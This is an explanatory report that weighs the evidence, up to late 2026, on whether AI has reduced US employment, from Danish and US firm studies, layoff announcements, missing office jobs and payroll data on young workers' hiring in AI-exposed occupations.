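Data up to December 2026 show no sign that AI has reduced total employment in the United States. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, and very few firms report cutting jobs because of AI. But studies of the whole workforce could easily miss a 1% loss of jobs. Office employment has also shrunk since 2023 while the rest of the economy has grown. AI may well have contributed to that decline, though nobody has established how much.

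### Danish workplaces that encouraged AI

The most precise finding of no effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and customer support specialists.

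The researchers compared how total hours changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots and at workplaces that did not. Because the method compares changes, a constant difference in size between the two groups does not count as an effect. They found no difference between the groups' changes in hours, and the margin of error excludes effects above 2%, or about two jobs at a workplace with 100 full-time employees. A separate comparison of workers who used chatbots with workers who didn't also ruled out average effects above 2% on earnings and hours. The researchers found no significant effect for accountants or any of the other ten occupations, but those estimates are less precise.

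An effect below 2% could still matter, and AI use differed less between workplaces than the comparison suggests. About 18% of workers used chatbots daily where employers encouraged it, compared with 7% where employers did nothing. Suppose each daily user reduced the labour an employer needs by a tenth of one worker. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots would then need only 1.1% less labour than those that did nothing (10% of the 11-point difference), which is too small to distinguish from zero in this study.

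The survey also reached only people who still worked in these occupations in June 2024, so it missed anyone who had already lost such a job. Humlum and Vestergaard partly addressed this by using the official records to follow everyone who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT, including people who later left. Those people's hours did not fall either.

A comparison between firms can also miss effects that reach all of them. If employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, employment would fall both at firms that had adopted AI and at firms that hadn't. The researchers think such effects were small, since the 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all hours worked in Denmark, and 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings.

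Workers saved time, but 85% of chatbot users spent at least some of it on other parts of their job. Some also had new work, such as checking what AI had written or, for teachers, detecting homework that students had done with it. Employers therefore seem to have used the saved time for more work instead of reducing staff. But the records end in December 2024, 16 months before Google's sample, and cover chatbots, not agents that can finish long tasks alone.

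### The mix of American occupations

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, have tracked the whole US workforce for longer. They argue in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. Their first report, from October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared and found broad stability. The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but this began before AI was widely used, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025).

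The group's early 2026 update found that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer, according to a summary of Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*. In June 2026 the researchers still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. They did find that jobs had changed somewhat faster in the months after AI's launch than after the arrival of computers or the internet.

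These results are good evidence against mass displacement, but the mix of occupations is a blunt measure. A common way to calculate how much it has changed is

½ × the sum of all changes in occupations' shares of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs.

If office workers fall from 21% to 20% of all workers and everyone else rises from 79% to 80%, the mix has changed by one percentage point. A loss of 1.5 million office jobs would change it by only about three quarters of a point. That loss is the largest recent claim about the United States backed by a named research institute's report, published in November 2026. Ordinary shifts between occupations could easily hide a change of that size. If employers cut hiring equally in every occupation, the mix would not change at all.

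Other studies of American workers have reached conflicting results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that pay rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. But it cites Dominski and Lee, who linked greater exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Exposure scores depend heavily on the assumptions used to calculate them, so two teams can rank the same occupations differently and reach opposite results.

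### Job advertisements

Job postings should react to AI sooner than total employment, because an employer can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa examined US online job postings from 2018 to 2025 in the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026). They used exposure scores from Anthropic, which are higher when people's recorded use of AI for a task is mostly to automate it rather than to get help with it. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

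Job postings for occupations more exposed to AI fell relative to postings for less exposed ones, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. If AI had caused the decline, the gap should have opened only after the release. Audoly and colleagues conclude that AI may have contributed to the slowdown in hiring but was not its main cause.

The decline's early start is a strong argument against blaming AI for all of it. It also makes any later effect of AI hard to measure, because nobody knows how the decline would have continued without AI. If recruiting in exposed occupations would have recovered in 2024 as employers adjusted to higher interest rates, but AI prevented this, the gap would have stayed roughly constant, as it did.

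The researchers include margins of error in their charts but do not state the smallest effect they could have detected. Job postings also leave out dismissals, and a company can advertise a job without filling it. Even large job losses in exposed occupations might barely affect national employment, since fewer than 10% of workers are in occupations that score 0.4 or more. If those occupations lost a tenth of their jobs, total employment would fall by less than 1%.

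### What firms told the Census Bureau

A survey of employers can include what Google's records leave out, such as software that a company runs through a paid API. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the US Census Bureau asked businesses about AI in a supplement to its regular survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked.

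They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business, such as marketing or finance. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. TechInformed reported that just over 21% of firms used it by the second quarter of 2026. These figures aren't comparable with the Census Bureau's older ones, because the bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it then broadened the question to "any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

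Of the firms that reported any effect on tasks, 66% said AI only helped with existing tasks. Another 25% said it helped but also replaced tasks, created new ones, or both. Among firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number. These answers support Google's broad finding that AI helps workers, and employers have much less reason than Google to promote AI.

Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their number of employees. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, an earlier Census study by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that AI had increased or decreased employment at about 5% of the firms using it, and that firms expected this share to rise to nearly 12%. The two surveys asked different questions, but the later one gives no sign of a surge in job cuts.

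However, the share of firms that report cuts can differ from the share of jobs lost. Suppose 100 firms employ 1,000 people in total, and one of them employs 500. If only that firm cuts a tenth of its staff, 1% of firms report a reduction but 5% of jobs are lost. Firms may also overlook people they never hired. If an accounting firm buys software instead of hiring two juniors, its headcount stays the same, so its manager could truthfully report no reduction.

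Bonney and colleagues found that job cuts were more common in firms that used AI in more parts of the business and had made larger changes to their operations to accommodate it. After accounting for both, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' own use of AI for tasks such as writing and searching for information. This is the most important result for judging ATLAS, because Google's study mostly recorded workers' own use and left out the business products that firms would build into their operations. The study may therefore have missed the kind of AI use that goes with job losses. The link between job cuts and wider use of AI does not prove that AI caused the cuts, since firms that reorganize with AI may also be cutting costs in other ways.

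Other surveys of employers also suggest small effects. The New York Fed (2026) reported that layoffs because of AI remained uncommon and that firms mainly responded to AI by retraining staff. Some had reduced hiring, while others had hired people to help them use AI. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, described in the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 69% of businesses used AI, compared with 18% in the Census Bureau's data for the same months. The figures probably differ because different firms answered and they counted different things as using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite the executive survey as finding limited effects on employment so far.

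Spending records don't depend on what managers choose to report. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) compared AI spending with employment at 21,559 US firms. The firms that spent most on AI grew their workforce by about 10% after adopting it, while light spenders showed no significant change. This is evidence against the idea that firms usually adopt AI to cut staff, but fast-growing firms may have more money to spend on it. The heavy spenders may also have grown by taking business from rivals. All the firms were customers of Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, and may not be typical.

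### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

American employers blamed AI for 142,393 planned job cuts between January and November 2026, more than two and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, compiled the figure from companies' announcements. Employers attributed 21% of all announced cuts to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

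Over the same period, total announced job cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. More than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% from an unusually high level. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than a year earlier, and insurers announced more than twice as many.

The cuts that companies blamed on AI came in bursts. The table combines the totals from 中财网 and Blumenfeld with earlier totals from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The August to October row is the remainder after subtracting the other months of 2026.

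| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | Average per month | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | about 4,600 | under 5% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | about 16,100 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | about 8,700 | about 2,900 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 | 28% |

November's figure was more than 16 times October's. AI's ability to replace workers cannot have changed that much in a month, so the monthly count mostly reflects when a few large companies announce their plans. Some of those plans also span several years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, a plan that may have as much to do with factory and warehouse machinery as with language models.

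Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who dismisses 1,000 people because sales are falling can present the decision to investors as progress by crediting AI. Critics call this "AI washing". Human Resources Director points out that the layoff count records the reasons employers give, which nobody checks independently. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, told the publication that labour data did not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

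Companies can also understate AI's effect on jobs. Amazon cut over 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy, according to the summary of Fortune's story. A company worried about its reputation might prefer that explanation even if AI had made the cuts possible. Layoff announcements also don't include jobs that disappear without a layoff, such as when an accountant retires and her firm gives her work to software.

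Even if employers' statements are taken at face value, the cuts they blamed on AI in 2026 would amount to less than half a percent of American office jobs, assuming all the cuts were to office jobs and had already happened. The more informative change in November was that companies outside the technology industry also blamed AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that those blaming it were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If that continues, it will be harder to dismiss such statements as technology companies advertising their own products.

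### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, gave the largest estimate of possible job losses. They reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict, and attributed the gap to slower hiring rather than layoffs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

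White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Total employment therefore grew by 3.7 million, which helps explain why unemployment stayed low, since a graduate who wanted to be an accountant but works in a warehouse counts as employed.

The decline of 700,000 was measured, but the gap of 1.5 million depends on a forecast of what would otherwise have happened. The researchers projected 33.4 million jobs by extending the trend from 2005 to 2019. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, got a much larger gap by using a shorter period and extending the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019.

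| Compared with | Missing white-collar jobs |
|---|---|
| Actual employment in April 2023 | 0.7 million |
| Trend from 2005 to 2019 | 1.5 million |
| Trend from 2015 to 2019 | about 3 million |

The longer period includes the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which lowers its average growth. Neither trend is obviously the right one. Levanon counted workers in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, so his figures include a bank's security guards but not a hospital's accountants.

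The researchers named two rival explanations. One is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and have since corrected for it. The other is that higher interest rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Both fit the timing of the decline better than AI does. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out that same month, so the decline began too early for AI to have replaced many office workers.

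Over-hiring becomes a weaker explanation the longer the decline lasts. If companies had hired two years' worth of new staff too early, they could have stopped recruiting for two years and then resumed, but white-collar employment was still below its peak after more than three years. Levanon argues that the steady growth of the late 2010s continued while interest rates were rising, which is some evidence against higher rates as the cause. Rates rose much further after 2022, though, so the late 2010s are a limited guide.

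Axios also reported that employment in these sectors had fallen by 1.9% from its peak by early 2026, although their output kept growing. This would fit with AI making office workers more productive and employers hiring fewer of them as a result, but also with companies dismissing people they didn't need. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists corrected over-hiring, simpler operations and automation together as causes, without giving a share for each.

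Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't is a better test than comparing employment with an old trend. The studies of Denmark and of Ramp's customers made this comparison, and neither found that adopters were shrinking. The Danish records end in 2024, and Ramp's heaviest spenders may have grown for other reasons, so AI could still explain some of the American gap of 1.5 million. But the results make it hard to attribute most of that gap to AI.

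The sponsors of the gap estimate also have a stake in it. RAISE US started with more than $500 million to spend on training and similar programs, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. A large estimate of missing jobs makes the group's work look more urgent, although its partners would presumably prefer that the public not blame AI.

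## Hiring of young workers

Employers have hired fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in those jobs has not declined similarly. In a large sample of US payrolls, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. AI has probably contributed, though nobody has established how much. Google's records can't be used to measure AI's effect on hiring because they cover conversations at work, which excludes people who were never hired.

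### The graduate who was never hired

Suppose an accounting firm usually hires a graduate each September to write first drafts of small clients' accounts. This year a senior accountant has Gemini write the drafts and corrects them, and the firm does not hire a graduate. ATLAS would probably label her conversations as partial drafting, which counts as collaboration. Nobody has lost a job, so the firm has no layoff to announce. Her conversations would look the same if the firm had hired a graduate and given him other work.

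Iscenko and colleagues accept that ATLAS can reveal little about entry-level hiring. To find out whether employers are hiring fewer graduates, researchers need payroll records broken down by age and occupation.

### Payroll records by age

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ over 26 million US workers, and the study's sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the 2023 estimates that Google also cites.

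Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers and customer service staff. It grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%.

About half of this gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so the gap does not mean that 19% of young people's jobs in exposed occupations have disappeared.

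Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% lower than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group had risen, by as much as 11% at ages 35 to 40. For all ages, employment rose by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6% across all occupations.

The small share of young workers in exposed jobs helps explain why studies of the whole workforce find little effect on employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two groups most exposed to AI. Even if the entire 21-percentage-point difference in employment growth came from lost jobs, total employment would be at most about 1.2% lower.

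The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in base pay, though their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers may be slow to change pay, or AI may be pushing it up in some jobs and down in others.

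ADP has since become more involved in the research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reported that ADP's Nela Richardson was working with Brynjolfsson on a public dashboard that tracks the results. ADP also helps fund the Stanford laboratory and can review the paper to protect confidential information.

### Occupations where AI automates and where it helps

The result most relevant to Google's claim comes from separating kinds of AI use. For each occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the shares of related Claude conversations that Anthropic had labeled as automation and as augmentation. They then estimated how each share, along with the overall amount of Claude use, was related to the change in employment.

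The table shows differences in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points. The last two columns compare occupations that are one standard deviation apart, a fairly typical difference.

| Age | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed | More automation | More help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
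| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

In the first column, only the figure for the youngest workers is clearly different from zero. More automation went with lower employment growth for workers up to age 30. More help from AI had no clear link to employment growth for young workers, but it went with slightly higher growth for those over 40.

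This partly supports Google's reassurance, because young workers' employment has not fallen in step with AI use where people mostly use AI for help. But it also suggests that automation can affect young workers even when it is a minority of AI use, and that an average across all occupations and ages would not show this.

The labels also come from Anthropic, whose definition of automation is broader than Google's. Some of the AI use associated with falling employment among young people would therefore count as collaboration in ATLAS.

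The conversations come from Claude's users in general, not from the firms in ADP's records, so the comparison can't show that an employer who stopped hiring juniors had automated their tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from experience. For example, Gemini can supply the depreciation rules a new accountant knows, but a senior accountant also knows which clients tend to forget invoices. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how many workers had degrees. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on practical knowledge, and this result remained significant after the same adjustment.

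### Firms that adopted AI

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, so a comparison between firms is a useful second test. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) makes this comparison using LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters were under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

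Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters relative to other firms, and the decline reached about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm, which controls for anything that affected the whole firm equally, also gave a decline of roughly 9%.

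The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, and juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that, after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' job advertisements for juniors, but not in those for seniors. This is closer to direct evidence of replacement than a fall in headcount, because it shows which work the firms stopped giving to juniors.

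Advertising for an AI specialist is a rough sign that a firm has adopted AI. It misses firms where staff simply started using chatbots, and firms that advertise such jobs may differ from others in ways that also affect junior hiring. The researchers found no significant difference in junior employment in the two years before a firm's first such advertisement, and an 8% decline two years after it. This makes it less likely that a pre-existing trend explains the decline.

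### Britain and Sweden

Bouke Klein Teeselink analyzed millions of British job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. King's College London (2025) reported that firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%, and that almost all of the effect was among juniors. These figures are consistent only if juniors held more than three quarters of the jobs, so "junior" may be a broad category, or the two figures may come from separate estimates. The study also measures which firms AI could affect rather than which firms used it.

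Swedish official records give a more precise result. Lodefalk and three co-authors (2026) compared occupations within the same employer, so a company-wide hiring freeze would not by itself produce a gap. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, with a margin of error from 4.9% to 5.8%, according to ProMarket. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. Those over 50 gained slightly, though that result depends more on how the researchers measured exposure. Employers made nearly all of the adjustment by hiring less.

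The same study found that AI did not cause the general drop in Swedish job advertisements since 2022. AI Sweden (2026) reported that the drop coincided with the economic slowdown. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. A weak economy can explain why employers advertised fewer jobs overall, and AI may help explain which jobs they stopped offering to young people.

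### When the decline began

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists who later helped write ATLAS, make the most detailed case against blaming AI for the decline. They argue that it started too early. For software engineers and customer service workers, nearly half of the fall that the Stanford researchers had found by 2025 had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this early fall, firms would have had to decide within about six months that a new and unreliable chatbot could replace junior staff, build it into their systems and change their hiring. OpenAI only released its API for ChatGPT in March 2023, and the version for large companies in August.

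Job postings began to fall even earlier. In a database of 238 million US postings, those for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Junior and senior postings then fell roughly in parallel, and junior postings stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing junior workers in particular, junior postings would probably have fallen further than senior ones.

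The Google economists also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and no new ones arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Workers also age out of the older groups, but younger colleagues replace them. A fall in employment among only the youngest workers is therefore weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems.

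In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded part of the argument about timing. When they accounted for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They wrote that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier declines. A start in 2024 fits much better with the pace at which companies adopt new software.

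It is harder for Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found a decline starting in early 2023. They suggest that employers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon, but had no data to test this. If those employers expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover.

The argument about birthdays explains why a cut in hiring shows up among the youngest workers, but not why firms cut hiring more in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the rate at which workers aged out of their group had not changed meaningfully, and that there was a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people can start work before 22 and the age group depends less on new graduates.

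The parallel fall in junior and senior job advertisements is harder to answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling, which makes advertisements a less reliable guide to hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found fewer junior advertisements at firms that adopted AI, but those firms are a small minority, so junior and senior advertisements could still have fallen in parallel across the economy.

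To support Google's argument, Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Census Bureau data in which only 12% of large businesses used AI by the third quarter of 2025. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it predates the bureau's broader question and could miss a firm that used AI for bookkeeping or recruitment.

### Interest rates, technology firms and the pandemic

Iscenko and Curto Millet think the main cause was interest rates, which the US central bank began to raise in March 2022, just as job advertisements started to fall. About 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. The Google economists consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more sharply in early 2020, when generative AI could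 not have been the reason.

At the Google economists' suggestion, the Stanford researchers tested this with estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were slightly less sensitive on average, since construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and makes little use of AI. Adjusting for interest rates barely changed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers, from 17.9 points to 17.8. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

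The later data are stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation. Interest rates stabilized and then fell, but the gap kept widening through June 2026. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms responded differently from other juniors to unexpected changes in interest rates.

Other critics blamed over-hiring by technology companies or distortions from the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo still argued that young people's difficulties reflected an economy where firms neither hire nor fire much. Over-hiring by technology companies can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in ADP's data is nearly the same without computing occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms.

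The pandemic explains some of the decline, but mostly the part before ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020. Their employment of young workers rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the rise by about November 2022. The other 17 points took young workers' relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 levels.

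### Education and remote work

Education is the most serious rival explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 to 9 points and was only weakly significant. In a second set of firms, it fell from 19 to 6 points and was no longer significant.

Whether this adjustment is right depends on why graduates' occupations have done badly. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the researchers should remove that effect, and the smaller figures are better. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which is true. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so worse education among graduates can't explain all of it.

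The effects of remote work are hard to separate from those of AI because many of the same jobs suit both. A firm may hire fewer beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, juniors' share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home.

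Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP's data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. Adjusting for remote work reduced their main gap only from 18 to 15 points. The disagreement remains unresolved because the two teams used different data, and one defined "junior" by type of position while the other defined it by age.

Danish data are further evidence against AI as the cause. As Iscenko and Curto Millet point out, Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment fell in Denmark, but they did not trace the decline to AI when they compared workplaces. Their data end in 2024, about when the Stanford researchers' stricter estimates start to show an effect.

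### What later data changed

The Stanford estimates have grown over time, but the best-known figures don't all measure the same thing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), the version that Google's economists responded to, reported a decline of 16% after adjusting for changes at each firm. The 19% in the current version comes from a simple comparison without that adjustment.

| Data up to | Adjusted for changes at each firm | Simple comparison |
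|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | |
| June 2026 | Same direction, but less certain | 19% |

The simple gap has widened with almost another year of data. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledged that the adjusted estimate had become more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data processing. That estimate was their best answer to the objection that exposed young people simply work at firms that were struggling anyway.

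The difference between automation and help also held up when Claude data from later reports replaced data from the first. Each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with 8.4 points less employment growth for the youngest workers, compared with 9.8 using the first report's data.

The gap between the most and least exposed young workers may not be the same size across the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in a large government survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the government weighted its survey. ADP's sample also has too few small firms, so it could miss young people who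 found work at them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau researcher's analysis of separate government records, which shows a similar pattern by age and industry.

According to Iscenko and colleagues, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in jobs more exposed to AI, but saw possible signs of slower hiring of young people. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs*, a newsletter article by The Intellectualist (2026) on research that found the same pattern, reports that entry of 22- to 25-year-olds into the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 14% since 2022. Anthropic's researchers therefore only partly agree with Google's economists.

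The most recent test is *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). It found no spike in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either. The study did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that suit remote work.

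These results are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get into accounting may take another job. In ADP's records, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs that young people lost in exposed ones.
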